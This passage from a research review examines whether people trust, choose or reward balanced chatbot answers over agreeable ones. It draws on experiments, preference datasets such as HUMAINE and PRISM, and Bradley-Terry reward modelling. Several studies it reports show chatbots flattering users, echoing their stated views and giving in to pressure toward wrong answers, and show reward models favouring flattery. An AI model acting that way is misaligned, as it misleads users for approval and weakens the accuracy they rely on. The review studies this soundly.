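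Stray and colleagues' results can't confirm or exclude this possibility, because participants chose between two positions without saying how strongly they held them. Neither the main paper nor its appendices report ratings by strength of view. Participants disliked only a small share of the balanced answers, so few readers can have been furious, but many could have been mildly resentful. Research on news gives no clear prediction either. Hansen and Kim's meta-analysis found that the hostile media effect grew stronger with involvement, but Krismer's did not. The released data would allow a check by comparing participants who took the same political side on all four of their issues with those who gave mixed answers. This check would be rough, because people can hold consistent opinions mildly or care intensely about one of several mixed opinions.

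### From a rating to a preference

All the balanced answers came from one model and followed one plan, so another format might have done better or worse. In the research proposal *Politically Neutral AI*, Stray (2025) planned to generate many variations of each answer and survey people about every one. The published study compared eight, so it shows that high approval from both sides is possible, but not how high it could go. Scores above 0.70 from either side were rare except for answers that took that side.

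The proposal also included factual questions with a well-established answer, and a measure of participants' opinions before and after reading. The study covers only disputes about values and policy, and doesn't report whether opinions changed. Its results therefore can't show whether readers would accept or resent balance on a question that the evidence has settled, or whether the answers they approved of had persuaded them.

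The ratings of the default answers will soon be out of date, because companies keep replacing their models. The *Washington Post* was testing newer versions of GPT, Claude and Grok a month after the study appeared. The comparison between balanced and single-side answers should last longer, since it depends more on how the texts are structured than on any company's settings. But the participants were Americans who take online surveys for money, and they chose between only two positions on each issue. In a country with several large parties, a reader might not find her view in either paragraph.

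The scores for the single-side answers may also understate how much people enjoy agreement. These answers were written without information about the reader, and didn't praise her or build on anything she had said. Rathje and colleagues found that people enjoyed an agreeable chatbot because it validated them. If an answer had told the reader that she had thought about gun control more carefully than most people, it might have scored well above 0.75, and the loss from balance would then look larger.

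Finally, an average loss of 0.06 could come from very different preferences. Perhaps 24 out of 100 readers would rate the balanced answer one step lower than the answer on their own side, and the other 76 would rate the two equally. Then nobody prefers balance, and most people might be happy with either answer. Or perhaps 50 readers would rate the balanced answer one step lower, 26 would rate it one step higher and 24 would rate the two equally. Then about a quarter of readers prefer balance and half prefer agreement, so a company might keep both kinds of user only by offering two chatbots. Each participant in the study read just one answer on any issue, so we can't tell from the ratings which case is closer to the truth. To find out, researchers would have to show the same person both answers, or let her talk with both chatbots and choose.

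## Whether a balanced chatbot is trusted as much as an agreeable one

Participants in Stray and colleagues' study read one short text on each issue. In a conversation, a balanced chatbot raises the opposing case repeatedly, so the user might come to see it as an opponent. Two research teams have directly compared balanced, agreeing and opposing chatbots. In the first team's study, on environmental policy, people trusted the balanced chatbot about as much as the agreeing one and clearly more than the opposing one. In the second team's study, on personal dilemmas, most people chose the agreeing chatbot when asked which one they would keep talking to. The studies differed in both topic and question, so either or both could explain the different results.

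### Trust after a discussion

In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 83 students whether economic growth helps environmental protection. Each student took a position, gave a reason for it and exchanged five to ten rounds of messages with a chatbot built on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. The researchers told the balanced chatbot to give one argument for the student's view and one against it in every reply, without agreeing or disagreeing. The reinforcing chatbot always agreed and added a supporting argument. The opposing chatbot always disagreed and gave a counterargument, in a respectful but firm tone.

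Average trust on a scale from 1 to 7 was 5.49 for the balanced chatbot, 5.17 for the reinforcing one and 4.56 for the opposing one. Students trusted the balanced and reinforcing chatbots significantly more than the opposing one, but the difference between the first two was not significant. Including a counterargument in every reply therefore did not significantly reduce trust when students also heard an argument for their own side.

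The groups were small, with 29 students in the balanced condition and 27 in each of the others. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the balanced and reinforcing chatbots runs from about −0.1 to +0.75, so the true difference could be a slight advantage for the reinforcing chatbot or a considerable one for the balanced chatbot. Researchers would need about 100 people per group to have a good chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in this sample. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that balance reduces trust little, if at all, on a topic like this, but weak evidence that it increases trust.

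Trust here meant that students rated the chatbot's advice as impartial and independent, as objective with no hidden agenda, and as credible. Two of these three ratings are about bias. The reinforcing chatbot, which agreed with whatever the student said, still scored well above the midpoint of the scale, much as users in Rathje and colleagues' experiments saw the agreeable chatbot as unbiased. But the balanced chatbot scored at least as well, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people see balance itself as bias.

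Several features of the experiment may have helped the balanced chatbot. It wrote about 1,028 words per conversation, compared with 679 for the reinforcing chatbot and 605 for the opposing one, because it had to give two arguments each time. Students may have trusted it more because it gave them more information. They also knew that they would next discuss the same topic with a person, so the opposing arguments were useful preparation. They rated the chatbot only after that ten-minute discussion, in which a research assistant followed a script, disagreeing with them and gradually moving towards consensus. The discussion may have changed how they remembered the chatbot.

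The opposing chatbot had to disagree with everything, so it switched sides whenever a student did, which probably lowered its score. Two students noticed that its opinions changed and considered it unreliable, and three others found it pushy or rigid. Some of the distrust was therefore reasonable. Song and colleagues also point out that few people are likely to see the relationship between growth and the environment as part of their identity. Students may be less patient with a chatbot that argues against their view on abortion in every reply.

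### Agreement with and without praise

Chatbots that agree with users often praise them too, and people may respond differently to agreement and praise. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026) varied the two separately in an experiment with 224 Americans, who discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. An earlier survey had found opinion on the topic fairly evenly divided. Every chatbot began with a neutral overview of benefits and concerns. Half continued to present both, whatever the user said. The other half adopted the user's position, telling supporters only about benefits and sceptics only about risks. Within each half, some chatbots were warm and complimentary, while others avoided praise and emotion.

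The balanced chatbots provoked more reactance than the agreeing ones. Reactance is the irritation and fault-finding that people show when they feel pushed towards a view. It was low for both, averaging 2.75 out of 7 for the balanced chatbots and 2.09 for the agreeing ones.

Sun and Wang then used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate reaction. They estimated that agreement provoked less reactance, which raised users' trust in the chatbot's competence by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.42) and also raised their intention to use the chatbot again. For emotional trust, such as the feeling that the chatbot would respond caringly, the interval included zero. These estimates are less secure than the difference in reactance itself, because the researchers could randomly assign the chatbots but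 not people's irritation. Someone who disliked the chatbot for an unrelated reason might have reported both more irritation and less trust.

Praise changed how authentic the chatbots seemed. Participants rated whether the responses felt artificial or insincere and whether the chatbot was pretending in order to please them. Sun and Wang reversed these ratings so that a higher score means more authentic:

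| Chatbot's manner | Agrees with the user | Presents both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Warm and complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral, without praise | 4.09 | 3.71 |

A chatbot that agreed and paid compliments seemed the least sincere of the four, perhaps because the combination made users suspect an ulterior motive. One that agreed in a dry, professional tone may have appeared to reach the user's conclusion on its own. The balanced chatbot seemed more authentic when it was warm, and was then rated almost as authentic as the dry one that agreed. Developers who want people to accept balance may therefore gain more from a friendly tone than from an impersonal one, although many people would associate an impersonal tone with neutrality.

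Participants weren't very good at noticing when a chatbot was agreeing with them. When Sun and Wang asked whether the chatbot had adjusted its opinions to match the user's, participants gave the agreeing chatbots an average of 4.58 out of 7 and the balanced ones 4.01. The difference was statistically significant but small, given that the two kinds of chatbot had nearly opposite instructions.

The balanced chatbot compared better with the agreeing one in Song and colleagues' experiment than in Sun and Wang's, possibly because the chatbots' instructions differed. Song and colleagues' balanced chatbot responded to each point the student made, giving an argument for it and then one against it, which can make a user feel listened to. Sun and Wang's listed advantages and drawbacks regardless of what the user thought.

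### A chatbot that pushes back

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) report a result that looks worse for balance. They had 200 Americans discuss stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version was "objective", one was mildly sycophantic, one was strongly sycophantic, and one had no added instructions about its manner.

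On five-point scales, participants rated the objective version an average of 3.66 for respect and the strongly sycophantic version 4.47. After Naveed and Fain adjusted for the topic and participants' initial views, the objective version scored 0.7 to 0.8 points lower on respect than each of the other three versions and about half a point lower on satisfaction. Participants also trusted it 0.52 points less than the version without added instructions.

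However, Naveed and Fain instructed this objective chatbot to judge the user's claims on their merits rather than set out both sides of a question. It was told to push back directly on errors and poor reasoning, point out flawed assumptions even when the user hadn't asked, and skip unnecessary praise while remaining respectful. A user who argued for the four-day week would have heard what was wrong with her argument, which makes this chatbot more like Song and colleagues' opposing one than their balanced one. The low ratings are evidence that people dislike having a chatbot correct them. Naveed and Fain could not tell whether the disagreement or the blunt manner was responsible, because their instructions changed both.

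The two sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the ordinary one on respect, satisfaction or trust either. But the ordinary version was already agreeable. In separate tests with two possible answers to each question, it chose the answer that matched the user's stated opinion 72% to 80% of the time, while a model unaffected by the user's opinion would have done so about half the time. Commercial models may already be as agreeable as most people want. Comparing a balanced chatbot with an ordinary one is therefore partly a comparison of balance with agreement, even if nobody has instructed the ordinary one to agree.

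### Which chatbot people keep

To learn what people would choose, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 American adults describe a personal situation they wanted advice on. Each person then had three short exchanges with each of three chatbots. The researchers labelled the chatbots only as Models A, B and C and presented them in random order. The sycophantic chatbot supported the user's views. The neutral one was supposed to present several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing, so it is the closest of the three to a balanced chatbot. The challenging one questioned the user's views and offered counterarguments.

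When asked which chatbot they would most want to continue talking to, 54.6% of participants chose the sycophantic one. Neither the order of the conversations nor the subject of the dilemma made a significant difference. The reported test statistic implies that the other two chatbots received 125 and 102 choices, so the neutral chatbot received at most a quarter of the total.

Most participants would probably still have chosen the sycophantic chatbot if the neutral one had been the only alternative. Even if everyone who chose the challenging chatbot had chosen the neutral one instead, the sycophantic one would have led by 273 to 227. Stray and colleagues' design did not allow this comparison.

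People who chose the sycophantic chatbot were more likely than those who chose any other to say that theirs understood them best. Compared with people who chose the challenging chatbot, they were more likely to say that theirs was the easiest to talk to, no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice, and less likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. Most of them were apparently not looking for objectivity, so their choice is poor evidence that they thought a balanced chatbot was biased.

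The other experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues support this explanation. In one, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic one gave higher ratings for understanding and care (by 0.54 standard deviations) and for validation and recognition of their strengths (by 0.73), but the two groups' ratings for practical advice and new perspective did not differ significantly. In another, people held 12 conversations over three weeks. Those with the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood from the start, and the feeling grew, even though the chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations. They also found it more helpful and were more inclined to follow its advice. The appeal of an agreeable chatbot therefore doesn't seem to fade quickly.

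The neutral chatbot may have been less appealing than a well-written balanced one. Ibrahim and colleagues made it by having GPT-4o write a reply without any instruction about stance and then remove any remaining validating or affirming language. All three chatbots had the same instructions about tone, but this editing could easily have removed sympathy along with agreement. Someone who describes a painful argument with her sister may want acknowledgement that it was painful, even from an adviser who takes no side. In Sun and Wang's experiment, balance seemed more authentic when it came with warmth, so participants might have chosen a warmer neutral chatbot more often.

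### Why trust, liking and choice differ

The four experiments used the same few words, such as "neutral", "balanced" and "objective", for quite different chatbots:

| Experiment | Topic and participants | Chatbot closest to balance | Compared with agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Growth and the environment; 83 students | One argument for the user's view and one against it in each reply | Trust 5.49 against 5.17, no significant difference |
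| Sun and Wang | Self-driving cars; 224 Americans | Benefits and concerns throughout | More irritation; less authentic only when the chatbot gave no praise |
| Naveed and Fain | Three policy proposals; 200 Americans | None; the objective version pushed back | Lower respect and satisfaction |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Personal dilemmas; 500 Americans | Several perspectives, with validating language removed | At most 25% of choices, against 54.6% |

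Even with identical chatbots, the results for trust and choice could have differed. Trust is a judgement about whether a source is reliable, and a person can trust many sources at once. Liking depends more on how the conversation feels. Someone may trust her accountant completely and still prefer to have dinner with somebody else. When people have to choose, as Ruth, the invented reader, did, a slight preference is enough to decide it. The 500 participants could therefore have trusted the neutral and sycophantic chatbots equally and still chosen as they did.

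A chatbot can also make people reconsider their views without earning their trust or approval, an effect that a developer who looked only at ratings would miss. In Song and colleagues' experiment, 59% of students changed their stated position after talking with the opposing chatbot, which they trusted least, compared with 31% after the balanced chatbot and 33% after the reinforcing one. The difference between the opposing and balanced chatbots was significant, but the difference between the opposing and reinforcing chatbots was not. Naveed and Fain found that people changed their opinions in about 37% of discussions, with no difference between their four versions. But people became less confident in 14% of discussions with the objective version, compared with 4% of those with the ordinary one.

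The support people said they wanted from a chatbot was a poor guide to what they enjoyed. Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people how important various kinds of support would be if they discussed a personal situation with either an AI system or someone close to them. People valued care and validation much more from someone close to them, but valued information about equally from both. Yet when people tried the three chatbots in the later experiment, feeling understood was the most common reason that distinguished those who chose the sycophantic one from those who chose the others.

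Unlike personal questions, political ones seldom involve judging the user's own conduct, and they give users more reason to want information. Users may need to know what their opponents will say, as the students did before their second discussion. A balanced chatbot should therefore lose fewer users on political questions than on personal ones. None of these four experiments tests this directly. The one that offered a choice was about personal dilemmas, and the three on public issues gave each participant only one kind of chatbot.

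### A chatbot for German voters

People sometimes consult a system because they want a fair comparison. Before German elections, millions of voters use Wahl-O-Mat, a website from the Federal Agency for Civic Education that compares their responses to policy statements with each party's positions. Zhu, Hartland and colleagues (2025), in *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting*, built a conversational version with GPT-4o and tested it with 331 German citizens in the week before the 2024 European Parliament election. Users could ask open questions about parties and policies. The chatbot then took them through policy statements and explained how their answers compared with the positions of the parties they had selected.

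Most participants thought the chatbot presented and compared the parties in a balanced way. Only 9.9% said it portrayed certain parties somewhat more positively than others, and 1.6% said much more positively. A majority also thought its account of the political perspectives was largely accurate, and most were willing to use a similar chatbot again.

The further right participants placed themselves, the more bias they perceived. Each step to the right on a scale from 0 to 10 multiplied the odds of reporting a higher level of bias by 1.32, so five steps would roughly quadruple them. The sample leaned left. The Greens were the favourite party of 23.6% of participants but won 11.9% of the German vote, while the conservative CDU/CSU was the favourite of 6.9% and won 30%. In a sample that matched the electorate, more people would probably have reported favouritism.

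These complaints could reflect hostility to even-handed coverage, or the chatbot's answers may have favoured left-wing parties. Zhu and colleagues had trouble getting language models to produce consistently conservative arguments, which makes the second explanation plausible. The study included no other chatbot or one-sided version for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the perceived fairness came from balance. Participants were also more familiar with such tools than most Germans, since 88% had used Wahl-O-Mat, compared with an estimated 37% of eligible voters.

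The chatbot may have been agreeable as well as balanced. Some participants worried that it repeated their opinions back to them, while others praised its counterarguments for making them more open-minded. A chatbot can describe every party fairly and still tell each user that her preferences are sensible, so someone who rates it as balanced between the parties may not have heard a good argument against her own view.

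### Whether the trust is well placed

Users benefit from trust only if they trust reliable systems more than unreliable ones. Naveed and Fain's experiment suggests that people often fail to do this. Before the discussions, the researchers tested the same four versions of the model on questions with known answers, repeatedly pressing each version to accept an incorrect answer. The objective version ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, the ordinary one 59.6%, the mildly sycophantic one 44.7% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%. The versions differed little in general knowledge, with all four scoring between 53% and 55% on a separate test without this pressure.

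Participants nevertheless trusted the objective version less than the ordinary one, while their trust in the strongly sycophantic version was not significantly lower. They could not discover the difference in accuracy, because they discussed policies on which reasonable people disagree. A user notices that a chatbot gives in to false claims only if she makes one and already knows it is false. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and trust in different tasks, so their results don't show that people would knowingly prefer a less accurate chatbot.

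A balanced chatbot deserves trust for presenting the other side's argument, which an agreeable one doesn't do, but either argument could still be inaccurate. When Song and colleagues checked their conversations, they found two with factual claims they could not confirm. In one, the balanced chatbot gave a precise growth figure for renewable energy and attributed it to an international agency. Two cases are too few to compare the chatbots, but students who trusted the balanced one for its impartiality could have come away with a doubtful statistic. Users who trust a chatbot for this reason could also be misled by false balance.

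Interviews with ten of the German participants suggest that they trusted the chatbot because it argued coherently and kept a professional tone, which one of them called "scientific". They knew that language models make mistakes, and several said they would check anything important. Yet few had questioned what this chatbot told them, and none could recall a specific error or instance of bias. One person who had never used a language model before had accepted its recommendations at face value. When reminded that the recommendations might be inaccurate, this person recalled that the chatbot had repeated their opinions and never disagreed.

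A one-sided chatbot can easily be given a professional tone. Sun and Wang found that agreement seemed more authentic in that tone, and they warn that this could lead people to trust a system more than its reliability justifies. Nine of the ten German interviewees wanted the chatbot to cite its sources so that they could check claims they doubted. Another suggestion was for an independent company to test such chatbots and certify that they are neutral, so that voters would not have to judge neutrality from how a chatbot writes.

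## What large collections of human ratings reward

Developers mostly train chatbots on people's choices between answers, and seldom on ratings of trust or fairness. They collect these choices in very large numbers and fit a reward model to them. In the collections that researchers have analysed, people seem to slightly favour flattery and slightly disfavour hedging. None of these collections directly shows whether people choose a balanced answer over a one-sided one.

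### From choices to scores

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning the results of paired contests into scores. If *r(x, y)* is the score of answer *y* to question *x*, the probability that someone chooses *y* over a rival *y′* is

*P(y beats y′)* = σ(*r(x, y)* − *r(x, y′)*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)).

The function σ turns the difference between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. If a balanced answer scores 1.0 and a single-side answer scores 1.4, the difference is −0.4 and the balanced answer wins about 40% of the time. Adding 10 to both scores would not change that probability, so a score is meaningful only relative to another.

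*Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) describes how developers fit a model that scores answers. They adjust it to minimise the sum of −log σ(*d*) over all recorded pairs, where *d* is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected one's. The sum shrinks as the model gives higher probabilities to the choices people made. If 60 out of 100 people choose the single-side answer over the balanced one, the best-fitting score difference is ln(60/40), or about 0.41. The difference is the same whether those 60 people thought the balanced answer was biased, found it dull or liked it almost as much.

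To find out what people reward, researchers measure a feature such as flattery in both answers of every pair and estimate how it affects the odds of winning. An answer that wins 60% of the time has odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. An odds ratio of 1.5 per standard deviation means that an answer's odds of winning multiply by 1.5 for each standard deviation of advantage on the feature. The standard deviation here is the typical spread of the differences between paired answers. If two answers are otherwise evenly matched, one with an advantage of one standard deviation would win 60% of the time, and one with an advantage of two would win 69% of the time. An odds ratio below 1 means the answer with more of the feature tends to lose.

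### What people chose in HUMAINE

HUMAINE is an ongoing study by Prolific, the recruitment company that Stray and colleagues used. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) describe the method in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. A participant picks any topic and sends each message to two anonymous models at once. After at least three turns, the participant compares the models on task performance, communication style, fluidity, and trust, ethics and safety, then names an overall winner or declares a tie.

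Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* covers the data to June 2026: 51 models, 23,707 people in the UK and the US, and 50,769 votes with a clear winner. The company estimated odds ratios from 49,383 of these votes, first by pooling them all and then with an adjustment for how strong each model was in general. The last column converts the adjusted figures into an answer's chance of winning an otherwise even contest when it has one standard deviation more of the feature:

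| Feature | Pooled odds ratio | Within-model odds ratio | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substance (achieves the user's goal) | 1.49 | 1.28 | 56% |
| Sycophancy | 1.33 | 1.12 | 53% |
| Length | 0.94 | 0.96 | 49% |

People rewarded useful answers more than flattering ones and didn't reward length. The reward for sycophancy is small but fairly certain, with a confidence interval of 1.10 to 1.15. It barely changed when Prolific took substance into account, so people weren't choosing flattering answers merely because those answers were more useful.

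A language model scored these features and may have scored warmth as flattery. Prolific's measure of sycophancy also covers ungrounded praise, which Sun and Wang found can affect users differently from agreement. The measure therefore doesn't show how people react when an answer takes their side of a political issue without complimenting them. Prolific also has a commercial interest in showing that human ratings are valuable, although some of its findings are inconvenient for a recruitment company. For example, age, country, education and ethnicity together explained only about 1% of the differences in how people judged. The odds ratios come from a post on the company's website, so they deserve less confidence than peer-reviewed estimates. Petrova and colleagues' paper, which analyses an earlier set of 28 models, is the better source on the study's design and on ties.

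Petrova and colleagues report that participants declared a tie on trust, ethics and safety in 65% of comparisons, but on the overall winner in only 10%. People usually had a favourite even when they considered both models equally trustworthy. If the main advantage of a balanced answer is that people trust it, the overall vote may often not reflect that advantage. However, participants who asked for a recipe or help with a spreadsheet had little reason to think about trust, and they might have noticed more differences in trustworthiness if they had asked about abortion.

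The overall vote also doesn't show mixed preferences. In about 17% of decisive votes, participants preferred the losing model on at least one dimension. They were somewhat less inclined to use the winner again than participants who favoured one model throughout (4.27 against 4.52 on a five-point scale). A reward model trained on the overall winner would still treat both kinds of vote the same.

HUMAINE records political affiliation. On average, a model's rank within a party group differed from its overall rank by 1.5 places, compared with 2.8 for age groups. So supporters of different parties liked broadly the same models, at least for the topics they chose. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) analyzed 3,740 votes from Democrats and 2,998 from Republicans, enough for a rough comparison of the two parties. But Prolific doesn't release the conversations, so outside researchers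 can't read the answers to see which were balanced.

### Why pooling exaggerates the reward for flattery

In a Bradley-Terry model, a feature's effect on an answer's score is the logarithm of its odds ratio. An answer one standard deviation more sycophantic scores 0.29 higher in the pooled data, but only 0.11 higher after the adjustment for model strength. Differences between models therefore account for about 60% of the apparent reward for sycophancy.

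Suppose that flattery has no effect on votes. A strong model beats a weak one 70% of the time because it reasons better, and it also gives the more flattering answer in 80% of their contests. The more flattering answer then wins 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62% of the time. Someone who pooled the votes would conclude that people like flattery, but adjusting for the models' strength would show that flattering answers win no more often than expected from the models' records.

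Prolific attributes the excess to weak models that are sycophantic, but this would have the opposite effect. If the weak model gave the more flattering answer in 80% of contests, that answer would win only 38% of the time, and pooling would make flattery appear to reduce an answer's chance of winning. For pooling to inflate the estimated reward for sycophancy, the models that win more often must also tend to give the answers that score higher for sycophancy. Prolific says elsewhere that the models that rely on flattery rank near the bottom, which is hard to reconcile with its odds ratios. It is unclear why the two estimates differ.

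A reward model is normally given the text of an answer without the name of the model that wrote it. If it can detect better reasoning, it can attribute higher ratings to that reasoning. If it can't, it may use flattery as a proxy for quality, which would move its reward for flattery towards the pooled figure. Pooling also inflates the reward for substance, but by less. Per standard deviation, the reward for flattery is less than half the reward for substance within models, but more than two-thirds of it in the pooled data.

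These small effects matter most when two answers are equally useful. By Prolific's estimates, surface qualities decided 6.6% of contests in mid-2025 and nearly 9% in 2026, as models became more alike in substance. A well-written balanced answer may be as useful as a well-written one that gives a single side, so these effects may matter when users choose between them.

### Hedging, commitment and balance

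Prolific also looked at calibration, meaning how well an answer's confidence matches the evidence. Better calibrated answers were slightly less likely to win, with an odds ratio of 0.91, or about a 48% chance of winning an otherwise even contest. Prolific concludes that people disfavour appropriate hedging and reward unfounded certainty.

Votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare anonymous models, point the same way. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, took 10,000 English conversations from the summer of 2024 and had a language model judge which answer in each pair showed more of various traits. They then measured how well each trait matched people's votes. Their measure, called strength, multiplies agreement beyond chance by the share of pairs in which the trait distinguishes the two answers. A trait that applied to a fifth of the pairs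 and had an agreement score of 0.5 in those pairs would have a strength of 0.10. The results most relevant to balance were:

| The answer... | Strength |
|---|---|
| makes more confident statements | +0.10 |
| acknowledges limits or uncertainty more | −0.05 |
| refuses to answer | −0.05 |
| has a more avoidant tone | −0.07 |

These effects are weaker than the effect for structured formatting (+0.17). The confidence result is also uncertain, because two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand and agreed barely more than chance on whether the trait applied to a given pair. The results are correlations, so people may have disliked something else about the avoidant answers.

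A balanced answer, like a hedged one, gives no verdict, but it can state each side's argument with complete confidence and say plainly which facts are disputed. The penalties for hedging and avoidance therefore apply to balanced answers only to the extent that people see the missing verdict as evasion, as some probably do. Prolific suggests that committing to a recommendation can decide close comparisons between answers, which would put any answer that endorses nothing at a disadvantage.

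Prolific's own test doesn't support that suggestion. The researchers showed a language model some conversations and the participants' choices, and asked it to explain the choices. It proposed features such as personalising the answer, naming sources and committing to a recommendation. When the researchers scored these features again with the choices hidden, adding them made predictions 1.4 percentage points less accurate. Prolific dismisses the explanations as rationalisations. The test covered several features together, so commitment could still have an effect of its own, but the report contains no good evidence of one.

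Other qualities could more than offset the penalty for calibration. Within models, more engaging answers were more likely to win (odds ratio 1.31), as were answers that addressed the user's own situation (1.21). One standard deviation of engagement adds about three times as much to the score as one standard deviation of calibration takes away. A developer who wants people to choose balanced answers should therefore worry more about making them engaging and responsive to the user's question than about the missing verdict.

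### What PRISM and Community Alignment leave out

No analysis from 2025 or 2026 seems to separate balanced answers from one-sided ones when people choose between paired answers to contested questions. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) comes closest. It analyzes 1,396 people's ratings of 29,347 answers from 21 models, using PRISM, an open dataset from late 2023. About 30% of the conversations were about controversial topics.

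Before talking with any model, participants rated how much various qualities mattered to them. "Summarises multiple viewpoints or different worldviews" averaged 76 out of 100, while reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54. After each conversation, participants rated how much the same qualities had influenced their choice of the best answer. The gap disappeared in these ratings, with multiple viewpoints averaging 66 and participants' own values 67. The two sets of averages aren't strictly comparable, because participants could mark a quality as not applicable to a particular choice.

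Chen and colleagues also counted phrases that signal different viewpoints. In the later turns of a conversation, when participants compared two answers from the same model, an increase of one standard deviation in these phrases changed the rating by 0.01 points on a 100-point scale. An increase of one standard deviation in length added 1.84 points. Participants seem to have been indifferent to the phrases, but counting them is a crude way to measure balance. An answer can mention what "some people believe" only to dismiss it, or present two strong cases without using any of the phrases. Participants did perceive more viewpoints in answers that contained the phrases, but the link was weak, and the link with answer length was at least as strong.

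A balanced answer usually needs more words than a one-sided answer, so a preference for length could be mistaken for a preference for balance. In the first turn of PRISM conversations, one standard deviation of extra length added 5.56 points to an answer's rating, and the effect was larger on controversial topics. Findeis and colleagues also found a preference for longer answers in Chatbot Arena, while HUMAINE's participants slightly preferred shorter ones. Many PRISM answers were very short (the median was 57 words), so extra length may have added information where it would now add padding. A reward model trained on PRISM might favour balanced answers only because they are longer, and one trained on HUMAINE might not.

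A more basic problem is that the way researchers collected PRISM keeps it from showing how much each side of an issue approves of an answer. Stray and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that participants asked different questions. *PRISM-X* (2026) explains that they wrote their own opening prompts and then rated answers from up to four models on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Suppose that Ruth, the invented opponent of the death penalty, asks why the state still kills people, and a supporter asks why murderers get to live. Each may rate a balanced answer, but they will read different answers. If the supporter gives a lower rating, the cause could be his opinion, his question or a weaker answer. The second reason is that PRISM doesn't record participants' positions on the issues. They described their values in their own words, but a person who writes that she values fairness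 and family could be on either side of the death penalty.

Community Alignment, the dataset introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), contains no political prompts, according to Stray and colleagues. Its prompts do touch on values, and *MixDPO* (2026) describes them as following established dimensions of cultural difference across several languages. They could show whether people prefer a traditional answer to a more modern one, but not how people on opposite sides of the gun control debate judge the same answer. Participants also marked only their favourite of four answers, so the dataset can't show whether a balanced answer that lost came second or last, as *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) points out.

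Stray and colleagues' own dataset has shared questions and recorded positions, but no direct choices between answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite an earlier analysis of existing preference data, in which Sharma and colleagues found that people more often preferred answers matching the user's views. The finding supports the idea that people want agreement, but the analysis doesn't separate balanced answers from opposing ones.

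### Whether a rating records a preference

Even the right pairs of answers would be of limited use if people had no settled preference between them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that people often lack one on questions about values. They draw on survey research going back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave almost random answers when an interviewer repeated a political question months later. People may answer to be cooperative, without having an opinion. Or they may form a preference on the spot from whatever comes to mind, and form a different one next time.

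Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of ratings in PRISM that the same person had given to nearly identical material. In 20% of these pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. The researchers then examined 44 inconsistent cases in which the question, answer and model were identical. One person had rated a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. They classified 25 of the cases as "non-attitudes", where the person had no real preference to report, and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot.

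In one example of a constructed preference, a person asked whether Kanye West was a good role model and rated the same neutral reply 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the reply could seem suitably balanced or evasive, depending on which thought was foremost in the person's mind at the time. A study that recorded only one of these ratings would count the person as either satisfied with balanced answers or nearly indifferent to them.

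The evidence is weaker than the most striking examples suggest. The researchers selected the 44 cases because the scores differed, so the proportions apply only to inconsistent ratings. In 80% of the near-identical pairs, the scores were less than 15 points apart. PRISM participants rated several answers together, and an answer may reasonably score higher beside three poor ones than beside three good ones. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people often have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, and that someone who chooses an answer in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth learning from.

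In a large collection of choices, random inconsistency would pull results towards 50% and make a real preference look weaker, but more votes would still reveal its direction. A shift that affects many people in the same way would not average out. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) show this in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* by letting the Bradley-Terry probability depend on the rater's state of mind *s*. The reward model then learns the average of *p_s(y beats y′)* over the states that occurred during rating. They are concerned that stressful working conditions alter raters' judgements. This remains a hypothesis, but the formula applies to any temporary influence.

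Suppose that people choose a balanced answer over a one-sided one 60% of the time when they are thinking about fairness, and 40% of the time when they want a verdict. If half the raters are in each state of mind, the two answers split the votes evenly and get the same score. If the instructions ask for the "most helpful" answer, and this leads three-quarters of raters to want a verdict, the balanced answer wins 45% of the votes. It then scores 0.20 lower than the one-sided answer, about twice the penalty that Prolific's figures imply for one standard deviation of calibration. Collecting more votes under the same instructions would make the estimate of this gap more precise but would not remove the gap.

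Ghafouri and colleagues found signs of a systematic pattern in a second dataset, where people rated how harmful prompts were. People who rated similar prompts inconsistently also tended to rate them as less harmful, and removing these raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. It is unknown whether inconsistent raters also rate balanced answers higher or lower than other raters do.

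People can also appear inconsistent when there is too little data about them. Chen and colleagues split each PRISM participant's conversations randomly in half and used each half to estimate how much weight that person gave to features such as length. The two estimates were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.02. But the correlations were nearly as low when the researchers simulated people with stable tastes and the same small number of conversations. Six conversations are therefore too few to show whether a person has no preference or has one that is hard to measure.

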